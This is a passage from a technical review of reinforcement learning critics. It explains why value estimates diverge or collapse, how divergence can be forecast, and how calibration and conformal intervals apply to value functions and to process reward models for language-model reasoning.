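Yue and colleagues extend this calculation to neural networks. They call the feedback self-excitation, and their measure of it is the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM. It starts from a quantity G(x, y), the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs x and y. G shows how strongly an update at one input moves the prediction at the other. With a single recorded step from x to x′, SEEM is:

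γG(x′, x) − G(x, x)

In the one-weight example, the gradients are 1 and 2, so this quantity is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Each update multiplies the gap by 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.08, the same factor as before. For a whole dataset, G becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of inputs, and SEEM is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. A positive SEEM means that some pattern of errors grows.

The theory assumes an extremely small step size and a phase of training in which the actions with the highest estimated values no longer change and the pattern of influence between inputs stays fixed, apart from its overall scale. Yue and colleagues observed such a phase in their offline experiments but could not explain why it occurs. Their analysis does not cover slowly updated target networks or online learning, where new data keep changing the pattern.

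Under those assumptions the predictions were accurate. In one run with plain gradient descent, a line fitted to the inverse of the predicted values between updates 450 and 500 reached zero at update 605, and the network's outputs became invalid at that point. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the theory predicts that values grow in proportion to the number of updates raised to the power of the number of layers. Values in the three-layer networks did grow roughly with the cube of training time.

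Much of the feedback came from extreme actions. In a simple network without normalisation, changing the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) caused a change about 4.5 times as large at the distant point (4, 4). Layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the activations within a layer to a standard range, made this influence fade with distance. LayerNorm helped most where data were scarcest. With 1% of the recorded steps from nine simulated-robot datasets, it raised the total score of conservative Q-learning from 50 to 300, but with all the data, scores barely changed.

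Qiao and colleagues point out that Adam also has momentum, so each update depends on earlier gradients. They derive a recurrence for the prediction gap e:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 + β + η(1 − β)S)eₜ − βeₜ₋₁

Here η is the step size and β, usually 0.9, controls the momentum. S plays the same role as the matrix in SEEM but includes Adam's scaling of each weight. The next gap depends on the last two, so combining those two into one vector turns the recurrence into multiplication by a larger matrix. The gap shrinks to zero exactly when that matrix's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1.

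If Adam's scaling is set to 1 in the one-weight example, S is 0.8 and the spectral radius is 1.055, so the gap still grows, though more slowly than without momentum. If γ is 0.4, S falls to −0.2 and the spectral radius to 0.974, so the gap shrinks.

The condition is exact only for a simplified system. Qiao and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation and assume that steps are small and that the best actions, targets, gradients and Adam scaling stay fixed. In a real run, growing gradients make Adam reduce its steps. The fixed system grows exponentially when its radius is above 1, whereas Yue and colleagues observed slower, polynomial growth with Adam. The condition is therefore better suited to detecting the start of divergence than to forecasting how large the values will become.

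In the two training runs that Qiao and colleagues plot, the radius stayed below 1 where the critic's loss settled and rose above 1 where it diverged. Their optimiser, AdamO, tries to keep the system stable by pushing the network's weight matrices towards orthogonality, which limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs. Both tests need gradients for many pairs of inputs, so they need much more computation than checking the size of the predictions.

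### States at the edge of reach

Many offline methods train a simulator from the recorded steps so that the controller can try any action, including those missing from the data. To stop the simulator's errors from building up, they run it for only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. Sims and colleagues found that these short rollouts create a new group of states whose values training never corrects.

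Suppose the delivery robot's simulated drives last ten steps, and the loading bay is ten steps from the nearest recorded position. A drive can end in the bay but never continue from it. The bay's value serves as a target for the state before it, but no update changes the bay's value in response to what happens there. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some controller can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no controller can reach it earlier. The same gap in the data let wrong values satisfy the Bellman equation in the two-state example of Fujimoto and colleagues.

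To separate this problem from simulator errors, they replaced the learned simulator with the true physics and left everything else unchanged. If simulator errors were the main difficulty, scores should have risen. The table shows three of their nine datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE was a leading method at the time, and RAVL is their own method.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true physics | RAVL, true physics |
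|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE and similar methods reduce the reward wherever the learned simulator is uncertain. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty is high, so the penalty happened to keep the controller away from them. With perfect physics, the penalty disappears because there is no uncertainty.

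The value bound supports this explanation. The sampled rewards stayed below 10, which at γ = 0.99 limits values to at most 1,000. Inflated rewards from a faulty simulator would have had to be around 10⁸ to account for the predicted values.

An experiment in a small test world provides more direct evidence. The controller moved a point around a plane in a 30-step task, with rollouts of 10 steps. Its return rose for about 25 rounds of training, then fell as the controller began steering towards places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds, it regularly reached edge-of-reach states, where it got no corrective feedback, and its value estimates grew without limit. When the researchers supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, the controller learned the task.

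RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their predictions as the target. In the test world, the predictions varied most at edge-of-reach states, so taking the lowest reduced the target most where overestimation was a risk. This protection would fail if all the critics extrapolated to the same high value.

### Forecasting divergence in 612 training runs

Online learners can correct their value estimates by acting, but they can also diverge if they train many times on each new piece of data. Bu and colleagues studied this in 612 runs, 67 of which repeat or continue others, on five simulated-robot tasks. They mostly used soft actor-critic, with 2 to 16 updates per step of experience. The critics were deliberately fragile, with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation. At 16 updates per step, all ten of these wide networks diverged on the Walker2d task within 30,000 steps. None of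 24 networks with 256 units per layer and a smaller batch size diverged within 40,000 steps.

An automatic guard stopped a run when the critic's loss exceeded 10⁸, the average |Q| in a batch exceeded 10⁶, or either was no longer finite. The loss triggered 155 of the 157 stops, usually while |Q| was in the hundreds of thousands.

At four updates per step, runs that differed only in random seed had different outcomes. The guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps. Bu and colleagues measured how fast log |Q| rose between steps 5,000 and 15,000, before any of these stops, and tested whether faster growth predicted an earlier stop. Their measure was concordance, the share of pairs in which the run that stopped first also had faster growth, counting only pairs where the order of stopping is known. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was 0.78 on Walker2d (95%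 interval 0.69 to 0.86) and 0.98 on Ant (0.96 to 1.00).

The warning came early in the Walker2d runs that later stopped. At step 15,000, |Q| still had to grow by a median factor of 122 before the stop, which was about 45,000 steps away. Extrapolating the early growth of log |Q| linearly would have predicted the stop about 32,000 steps too soon, because growth slowed over time in every stopped run the researchers examined, as the theory for Adam predicts.

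They also asked whether the critic's internal features gave a warning. *Feature rank* is the number of independent directions in the activations of the last hidden layer. Islam and colleagues calculate a version of it in four steps:

1. Pass 1,024 states through the network and record the activations as a matrix.
2. Subtract each unit's average.
3. Compute the singular values, which measure how much the activations vary in each independent direction.
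4. Count how many singular values, starting with the largest, make up 99% of their total.

Bu and colleagues use a related measure, the effective rank, which also falls when a few directions dominate. They also count *dormant* units, whose average activation is zero or very small compared with the rest of the layer.

The next table gives the probability that each measure, taken at step 15,000, ranks a run the guard later stopped above a run it did not stop.

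| Measure at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the predictions | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Size of the predictions | 0.788 | 0.974 |
| Fall in feature rank after learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

Dormancy predicted no better than chance. Its scores were below 0.5 because testing on one left-out run at a time lowers the score of an uninformative measure. Without that procedure, the scores were 0.530 and 0.431.

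The size of the predictions, |Q|, worked as well for forecasting as their growth rate, so a tester could just read |Q| at step 15,000. On Walker2d, the fall in rank worked about as well, which limits what the paper's title can mean. In most runs, rank fell when the critic started to learn. This early fall was sharp on HalfCheetah, yet the guard stopped none of those runs. The later fall in rank began at about the same time as the growth in |Q|, and the experiments do not separate the two.

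On HalfCheetah, a critic can keep learning with most of its units dormant. At 16 updates per step, more than three-quarters of the units were dormant, yet the median return rose from 24.5 at around 25,000 steps to 425.5 at 60,000, and |Q| stayed in the hundreds. Dormancy may still be harmful. In six matched pairs of runs, periodically resetting the critic raised the median return at 60,000 steps from 505.5 to 1,228.8, but a reset changes every weight in the critic, so the gain may have had other causes. In a longer test, one of four HalfCheetah runs reached a |Q| of 6,240 and finished with a return of −354.5 without the guard stopping it.

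The title's other claim, that growing |Q| is not recoverable, is also too strong. The guard ended every run it flagged, so nobody knows whether those runs would have recovered. Four unflagged Ant runs continued to 200,000 steps. In all four, |Q| peaked between 8,180 and 69,700 and then fell to between 264 and 371, although in three it was rising again by the end.

### Thresholds and remedies

To act on the forecast, a developer needs a threshold growth rate above which to abandon a run. A threshold fitted on some Walker2d seeds and tested on others saved 9.9% of the total training steps. But the threshold has to be precise, because lowering the best Walker2d threshold by 5% turned the saving into a loss of about 152,000 steps.

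Thresholds also transferred poorly between tasks. The Ant threshold would have abandoned 57 of the 64 Walker2d runs, for a net loss of about 688,000 steps. The Walker2d threshold caught only 4 of the 11 Ant runs that the guard later stopped, and saved 94,000 steps, compared with 247,000 for Ant's own threshold. For TD3, a related learning method, early growth did not predict the stops clearly better than chance. A developer would therefore need labelled runs for each task and method. The researchers estimate that the steps used in the 64 Walker2d calibration runs would be recovered only after 584 more runs.

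Preventing divergence avoids the need for a threshold. Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of Walker2d runs, in which one run of each pair used LayerNorm in the critic and the other did not. The guard stopped 17 of the runs without LayerNorm and none of the runs with it. The median share of dormant units was 83% without LayerNorm and about zero with it. But in the 15 pairs where neither run was stopped, the median return was lower with LayerNorm (84.8) than without it (251.7).

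This loss of return contrasts with the gains that Yue and colleagues found. Their largest gains came from small offline datasets, where divergence had ruined the controllers, while these 15 plain critics had not diverged far enough to trigger the guard. The runs also lasted only 80,000 steps, so the LayerNorm critics may have been learning more slowly. The experiment shows that preventing divergence can reduce return early in training, but it doesn't establish the effect after full training.

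### Value collapse and the critic separation gap

A critic can also fail by predicting nearly the same value everywhere. If half of the robot's deliveries succeed and the critic always predicts 0.5, its average signed error is zero and its predictions are perfectly stable, but nobody can use them to choose a route or decide when to call for help.

Islam and colleagues measure this with the *critic separation gap*. They rank recorded episodes by return and subtract the average Q-value of the state-action pairs in the bottom 20% from the average for the top 20%. The gap is 0.8 for a critic that predicts 0.9 for the good episodes and 0.1 for the bad ones, and 0 for a critic that predicts 0.5 for both.

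The researchers applied the measure to controllers that trained on a fixed dataset and then continued training online without it. Part of each controller was a model that imitated recorded behaviour. If this model kept training online, it could imitate only the controller's own recent actions. The actions became less varied, the new data covered fewer situations, and the critic's feature rank and separation gap both fell. For one method, the final success rate on a two-cube task was 0 when the imitation model kept training and 0.977 when the researchers froze it after offline training.

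They believe the loss of features caused the gap to shrink. Another explanation is that the critic was partly right, because a controller that always fails has similar true values in most states, regardless of how well an earlier controller did there. Rollouts from the same states would show how much of the shrinkage was due to error in the critic's estimates.

The gap also depends on the scale of the predictions. Multiplying every prediction by 1,000 multiplies the gap by 1,000, so a diverging critic can appear to separate good cases from bad ones extremely well. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the predictions removes this effect.

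### Stable predictions that are still wrong

In the one-weight example, the predictions diverged because both states shared a weight. Now suppose the critic stores a separate value for each state, and the second state's value happens to start at 50. If the data contain no step out of the second state, its value stays at 50 and the first state's value settles at 0.9 × 50 = 45. Updating one state's value no longer changes the other's, so SEEM is 0 − 1 = −1, which correctly indicates that training will converge, but the values it converges to are wrong because both true values are 0.

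Value estimates were also far from accurate in the Walker2d runs that the guard never stopped. The median final |Q| in these runs was about 104,000. At γ = 0.99, true values of that size would require rewards and entropy bonuses averaging about 1,040 per step, but the median final return for a whole episode was about 210. LayerNorm reduced the problem but did not remove it. The median peak |Q| in the runs with LayerNorm was 5,190, which would require about 52 per step.

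The runs' returns reflected little of the difference between them. The median best return was 486 in the Walker2d runs that the guard stopped and 424 in the others, and early growth in |Q| had almost no correlation with the best return.

The median |Q| in the narrower networks was 264 at step 15,000, 268 at 30,000 and 213 at 40,000. These values are steady and far smaller, but Bu and colleagues did not compare them with the returns that followed, so their accuracy is unknown.

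An average |Q| can also stay low when values diverge in rare states. If 99% of the predictions in a batch are 100 and 1% are 10,000, the average is 199. This is well below a limit of 1,000, but checking each prediction against that limit would expose the error.

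## Calibration, overall and in held-out regions

A critic is calibrated if its predictions are right on average among cases with the same prediction. If the delivery robot's critic predicts 0.7 in a thousand different situations, for example, about 700 of those deliveries should succeed. For every value v that the critic predicts:

the average return from all states where V(s) = v should equal v

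As with average bias, one run from each state is enough to check this.

The drawback is that errors within a group can cancel. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 in half of the thousand situations and 0.9 in the other half. The prediction of 0.7 is calibrated but wrong by 0.2 every time. In general:

average squared value error = average squared calibration gap + average variance of the true values among states with the same prediction

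In this example the calibration gap is 0 and the variance is 0.04.

Calibration and ranking accuracy are also independent. Halving every prediction keeps the states in the same order but ruins the calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald et al., 2025) points out that choosing the best of several candidates only requires the right order. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov et al., 2019) notes that a model can be calibrated but useless if it assigns the same average probability to everything. It argues that good predictions must also be sharp, meaning as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows.

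A prediction interval gives a range for a single return, and it is valid if returns fall inside it as often as stated. In the side corridor, where the robot succeeds 20% of the time, a 90% interval has to include both 0 and 1. It would also have to include both if the robot succeeded 50% of the time, so a valid interval doesn't show that the predicted average is right.

### Three scores and a reliability table

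Let pᵢ be the prediction in case i and yᵢ the outcome, which is 0, 1 or a success rate measured over several runs. Researchers commonly report:

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average prediction − success rate|

Positive Brier score = average of max(pᵢ − yᵢ, 0)²

The positive Brier score penalises only overestimation. ECE needs bins because few cases have exactly the same prediction, so the tester groups similar ones. A reliability table lists the bins, here for an invented critic and 1,000 deliveries:

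| Prediction | Deliveries | Average prediction | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Above 0.7 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.04 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07. The average signed gap is only +0.03, because the underestimates in the last row offset some of the overestimates.

If all predictions within a bin are equal, the Brier score for these deliveries is 0.141. Correcting the predictions to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.94 would lower it only to 0.135, since most of the score comes from the unpredictability of single deliveries. That unpredictability also raises the positive Brier score, which is 0.093 for this critic and 0.070 for the corrected one when each outcome is a single success or failure. If the tester instead measured the success rate in each situation precisely, and it matched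 the rate for its bin, these scores would be 0.005 and 0.

### A calibrated critic that fails in a held-out region

Suppose a test contains 900 ordinary states with a true success rate of 0.9 and 100 held-out states with a true success rate of 0.2. The critic predicts 0.83 everywhere:

| | Ordinary states | Held-out states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True chance of success | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
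| Prediction | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Prediction minus true chance | −0.07 | +0.63 | 0 |

All the predictions fall in one bin, where they match the success rate, so the pooled ECE is zero. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can give constant predictions undeservedly good scores in this way. The average squared value error is 0.044, and nine-tenths of it comes from the held-out states.

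The critic's calibration also depends on the mix of states in the test. If half of the states came from the held-out region, the average success rate would be 0.55, and the same predictions would be 0.28 too high. Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives correct expectations, but only on average over the distribution of cases on which it is calibrated. The result doesn't cover part of that distribution or a different mix of cases.

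A tester can detect the problem by calculating the gap separately in each region. The tester should define regions by conditions that can be observed without looking at the critic's errors, such as which doors are shut. Otherwise, a tester who searches through enough groups will find a bad one by chance. Even with regions fixed in advance, if a tester checks 20 of them independently at the 5% level, a critic that is calibrated everywhere will fail at least one check 64% of the time. If regions are very broad, errors can still cancel out within them. For example, "unusual conditions" could combine a corridor where the critic overestimates with a ramp where it underestimates.

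### Small regions and the bias of binning

Estimating the average signed gap in a region takes relatively little data. With one run from each of the 100 held-out states, the measured success rate has a standard error of 0.04, so a gap of 0.63 would be unmistakable.

ECE needs more data because it takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, which turns random noise into apparent error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated critic is evaluated on 100 runs in a region, each with a chance of success near 0.5. With ten runs in each of ten bins, the average ECE would be about 0.12. With a single bin it would be about 0.04, but any real errors within the region could then cancel out and go unnoticed.

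Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model with scores distributed like those of a real image classifier. Across a million simulated samples of 200 cases each, the usual method with 15 bins of equal width systematically gave large calibration errors. For imperfectly calibrated models, the method can overestimate or underestimate the error. They found less bias when each bin held the same number of cases, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

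*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an optimal number of bins that grows with the cube root of the sample size. Even with that number of bins, the bound on the bias shrinks only with the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a confidence interval for a squared version of the error.

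Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins from the data. Their method keeps adding bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. This assumes that higher predictions go with higher success rates, which they justify partly by assuming no significant shift between datasets. A held-out region can break that assumption. If a critic predicts 0.9 where the true chance of success is 0.1, and equally often predicts 0.1 where the true chance is 0.9, the method stops at one bin and gives an error of zero.

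Another approach avoids choosing bins by fitting a curve instead. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that, for an average absolute gap, the curve only has to show correctly whether the critic is too high or too low at each predicted value. Getting the direction wrong matters in proportion to the size of the gap at that value. A small region may still contain too few cases to fit the curve.

### Process reward models on unfamiliar problems

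A process reward model scores the steps of a language model's written reasoning. If we interpret each score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from that step, the reward model is a value function for the language model. Park and colleagues at MIT and IBM tested how well calibrated these scores are.

For each problem, they had a language model write eight solutions and then sampled eight continuations from every partial solution. The measured success rate of a partial solution was the share of its continuations that were correct. They did this for six small language models on MATH500, which comes from the same dataset as their calibration problems, and on AIME24-25, a set of 60 harder competition problems from 2024 and 2025.

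The main process reward model in the study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consistently overestimated success. Its ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME24-25. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME24-25, the Brier score was 0.41, and overestimates accounted for 97% of it. A success rate measured from only eight continuations has a standard error of up to 0.18, but this noise adds at most about 0.03 to the Brier score.

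Some of the gap arises because the scores and the success rates measure different things. The process reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution, so the score is the same whether that model is strong or weak. Training labels can also differ from success rates. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes "hard" labels, which are 1 if at least one sampled continuation succeeds. If each of eight independent continuations has a 20% chance of success, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. A model that correctly predicted this probability would appear to overestimate the success rate by 0.63.

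Park and colleagues recalibrated the scores by quantile regression, using 500 problems from the MATH training set. They fine-tuned the process reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the measured success rate. For the quantile β, the loss on a prediction r and a measured rate p is:

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss weights an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. The loss is therefore lowest when about 10% of the measured rates lie below the prediction. The next table shows errors before and after this training, using the 50% quantile as the prediction.

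| Language model and problems | ECE before | ECE after | Positive Brier before | Positive Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AIME24-25 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, AIME24-25 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.282 | 0.066 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
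| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME24-25 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.402 | 0.034 |

The improvement on AIME24-25 is large, but low success rates make a low ECE easier to achieve there. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems in a single attempt, so a critic that always predicted zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. Predicting the 50% quantile, or median, also helps because the median can be near zero even when the average success rate is higher. If seven of ten partial solutions have a success rate of 0 and the other three have a rate of 0.5, the median is 0, but a calibrated prediction for the group would be 0.15.

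Calibration looks worse when every bin is weighted equally. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME24-25, the recalibrated model had an ECE of 0.078 but an equally weighted error of 0.399. Its predictions in sparsely filled bins were therefore still far off, although some of that error may be noise.

Simpler methods, such as rescaling all the scores or replacing each bin's scores with its success rate, typically failed to calibrate the predictions well on AIME24-25. They adjust equal scores in the same way, so they can't correct a score of 0.9 when the true success rate is 0.7 on one kind of problem and 0.2 on another. The fine-tuned model also uses the text, including the type of question and how far the solution has progressed.

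Overestimation matters when a program uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99 and p = 0.2, this is 21 attempts. A program that overestimated p as 0.83 would stop after three, with a 49% chance of success. In the study, the program using the original scores sampled about one solution per problem on MATH500, so its accuracy barely differed from that of a single attempt. With the 10% quantile from the recalibrated model, R1-Qwen-7B used 31% of the maximum budget of 64 samples and reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full budget.

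### Methods from 2026

Quantile regression estimates each quantile separately, so the 90% estimate can fall below the 50% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability. In one dimension, this means matching values in order, from lowest to highest. The resulting quantile function never decreases, and a user can query it at any level without retraining.

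On AIME24-25, the optimal transport method reduced ECE by an average of 52%, compared with 25% for the researchers' own version of quantile regression. The remaining errors were large, between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six language models. The comparison also favours optimal transport because its predictions were averages, which are better for calibration than the medians used for quantile regression. The MATH500 results include problems from training. The uncalibrated scores differ from those in Park and colleagues' study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

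Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, address noise in the training labels. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed, the true chance could easily be 0.4 or 0.6, yet standard training treats 0.5 as the correct answer. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts both a chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which determine a beta distribution over the true chance. Its standard deviation is:

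√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

At μ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the predicted distribution is 0.25 for κ = 3 and 0.05 for κ = 99. The model is trained to assign high probability to the observed number of successes, so it can predict a wide distribution instead of fitting every noisy ratio exactly.

Uncertainty about a label is only one source of error. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, also consider a change of language model between training and use:

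prediction − new model's true value = (prediction − old model's true value) + (old model's true value − new model's true value)

Suppose the predicted success rate is 0.80, the language model that generated the training labels would succeed 75% of the time, and a weaker one would succeed 40% of the time. With the weaker model, the total error is 0.40, of which 0.05 is the prediction's error for the original model and 0.35 comes from the change of language model.

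With the language model unchanged, prediction errors were centred near zero on familiar kinds of problem but were substantially larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker language model continued the solutions, the predictions were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. Both the problems and the language model had changed in that last test, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the overestimate.

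Their method trains several prediction heads on one shared network and gives more weight to those that seem reliable for each input. It then shifts weight towards the lower predictions, which helps only where the heads disagree. Averaged over four benchmarks of problems with images, its Brier score was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. Its positive Brier score was 0.148, compared with 0.195, and its ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257. BetaPRM did slightly worse than the standard model on all three measures, so modelling the label noise alone did not correct the overestimation.

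### Bellman calibration from logged data

All these tests required new continuations from the language model. With only a log from an older controller, a tester lacks the returns needed for ordinary calibration. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker check that needs only recorded steps. A critic is Bellman calibrated if, for every prediction v:

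v = the expected value of r + γV(s′), averaged over the states where V(s) = v

The Bellman equation requires the prediction to match the expected target in every state, while Bellman calibration requires them to match only on average across states with the same prediction. The true value function meets both conditions, but a wrong one can also be Bellman calibrated, because errors in states with the same prediction can cancel.

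The target has to describe the tested controller, although the older controller chose the recorded actions. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore combine a fitted model of the target, q, with a correction from the log:

estimated target = average of q(s, a) over the tested controller's actions + w × [r + γV(s′) − q(s, a)]

In the second term, a is the recorded action and w is the tested controller's probability of choosing it divided by the old controller's. Suppose the tested robot always drives on in the side corridor, while the old one did so on a quarter of its visits. Each recorded case of driving on gets a weight of 4, and the others get 0. If q predicts 0.5 and the true average target is 0.2, the correction averages ¼ × 4 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.3, which brings the estimate to 0.2. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or q is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

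To measure the calibration error, the tester fits a curve m that gives the average estimated target at each prediction, leaving out case i when calculating m for that case. Then:

squared calibration error ≈ average of (estimated targetᵢ − Vᵢ) × (m(Vᵢ) − Vᵢ)

The second factor comes from other cases, so the noise averages out, as it does when a tester splits a state's rollouts in half.

Van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound on the value error, with every error expressed as a root-mean-square over the states in the data:

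value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (Bellman calibration error + lost information)

Lost information is the error that would remain after replacing each prediction with the best number for its group. For the critic that predicts 0.83 everywhere, it is √0.044, or 0.21, because the prediction is the same in both regions. C measures how far a simplified version of the controller's behaviour, which tracks only the predicted values, drifts from the states in the data. It is 1 when the distribution of states doesn't change as the controller acts. Even then, at γ = 0.99, a Bellman calibration error of 0.01 allows a value error of 1, which is the entire range of values in parcel delivery.

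The same idea gives a way to recalibrate a critic without retraining it:

1. Sort the recorded states into bins by their original predictions.
2. Replace the prediction in each bin with the average estimated target there.
3. Recalculate the targets with the new predictions.
4. Repeat until the predictions settle.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested this on the Hopper task with critics for eleven controllers and 20 random splits of the data. The best version, which chose its bins from the data, reduced the Bellman calibration error to 0.787 times its original size, or 0.771 by the noise-corrected measure. The squared Bellman error was 1.002 times its original size, and the error in the estimated overall return was 0.978 times. The critics became more consistent with their own targets but showed little sign of becoming more accurate. Two simpler versions could increase the calibration error.

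The gains were larger in simulations that deliberately gave the critic a wrong scale. In one, the reward changed from r to 2 + 1.5r after training, and recalibrating on 100 recent samples reduced the average squared value error to 0.63 of its original size. This case favoured recalibration because the dynamics and the controller stayed the same. Every true value therefore became 1.5 times its old value plus a constant, and a straight line could correct all the predictions. A blocked door that lowers the values in one corridor would not change all values in this way.

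### Recalibrating on the wrong region

Recalibration adjusts predictions to match the outcomes in a given dataset. It can help in a new region only if the relationship between predictions and outcomes is roughly the same there. Suppose a tester recalibrates the constant critic using only the 900 ordinary states. The success rate in those states is 0.9, so every prediction rises from 0.83 to 0.90. This removes the error in the ordinary states but increases the error in the held-out states from 0.63 to 0.70.

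Adding more ordinary states would only make the correction to 0.90 more precise. A method that also takes the state as input can assign the two regions different values, as Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did for different kinds of maths problem. But if the calibration data contain nothing from the held-out region, the method's prediction there is an extrapolation. Success on AIME24-25 is evidence about one such extrapolation and doesn't guarantee that others will be accurate.

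The doubly robust estimate fails for a similar reason when the log lacks the relevant action. If the old robot reversed out of the corridor on every visit, no recorded action there gets weight, and the estimated target stays at the model's prediction of 0.5. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest calibrating Q-values on the recorded state-action pairs when coverage is limited. This avoids unstable weights, but the guarantee then applies to those pairs, not to what the tested controller would do.

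### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns a critic's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed coverage rate, even if the critic is poor. A simple version has four steps:

1. Set aside cases that the critic did not train on and whose returns are known.
2. Calculate the size of the critic's error in each case.
3. Find the size that 90% of these errors do not exceed, with a small adjustment for the number of cases.
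4. For a new state, report the prediction plus or minus that size.

The interval contains the new return at least 90% of the time if the new case is exchangeable with those set aside, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Park and colleagues use a one-sided version to put a lower bound on a success rate. Under the same condition, the true rate is above the bound with at least the chosen probability.

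This guarantee is also an average over all cases. In the test with 900 ordinary and 100 held-out states, intervals that contained every ordinary return and missed every held-out one would still have exactly 90% coverage. Computing coverage separately for each region would reveal the failure.

In tasks without an end, nobody ever observes a complete return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, estimate it by adding k observed rewards to a draw from a learned distribution of later returns. When the tested controller differs from the one that produced the data, they resample the data so that cases typical of the tested controller appear more often. The method improved coverage in synthetic tasks and in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Its theoretical guarantee weakens with errors in the learned distribution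 and in the resampling weights. If the learned distribution overestimates later returns in a region, the completed returns there will also be too high and can make an overestimating critic look accurate.

The resampling weights are density ratios, which measure how much more common a state is in use than in the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such quantities are hard to estimate, especially when states have many dimensions, and that this has limited the practical use of conformal methods under distribution shift. Reweighting cannot supply outcomes for a region that is missing from the calibration data. Thirty staged deliveries from the side corridor would measure the success rate there with a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.63.

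## Ranking actions, and whether accurate values make a better controller

Recalibrating a critic by adding the same amount to every prediction changes its errors but not which action it ranks highest. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the action with the highest predicted value, and it reaches a junction where turning left would lead to a delivery 62% of the time and driving straight on 60%. If the critic predicts 0.92 for left and 0.90 for straight on, both predictions are too high by 0.30, but the robot still turns left. With a critic that predicts 0.60 and 0.61, neither prediction is off by more than 0.02, but the robot drives straight on.

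If no prediction is off by more than e, the critic is guaranteed to rank two actions correctly only when their true values differ by more than 2e. The *action gap* is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. A small gap makes a wrong choice more likely but also less harmful, and at this junction the wrong choice loses only 0.02 in value.

The losses from individual choices can still add up. With γ = 1, a controller's expected return is lower than the best possible expected return by the expected sum of these losses over the episode, if we measure each loss with the best possible controller's values. Fifty choices that each lose 0.01 lower the chance of delivery by 0.5.

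### Measures of ranking

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that a critic puts in the right order. *Kendall's tau* subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones:

τₐ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

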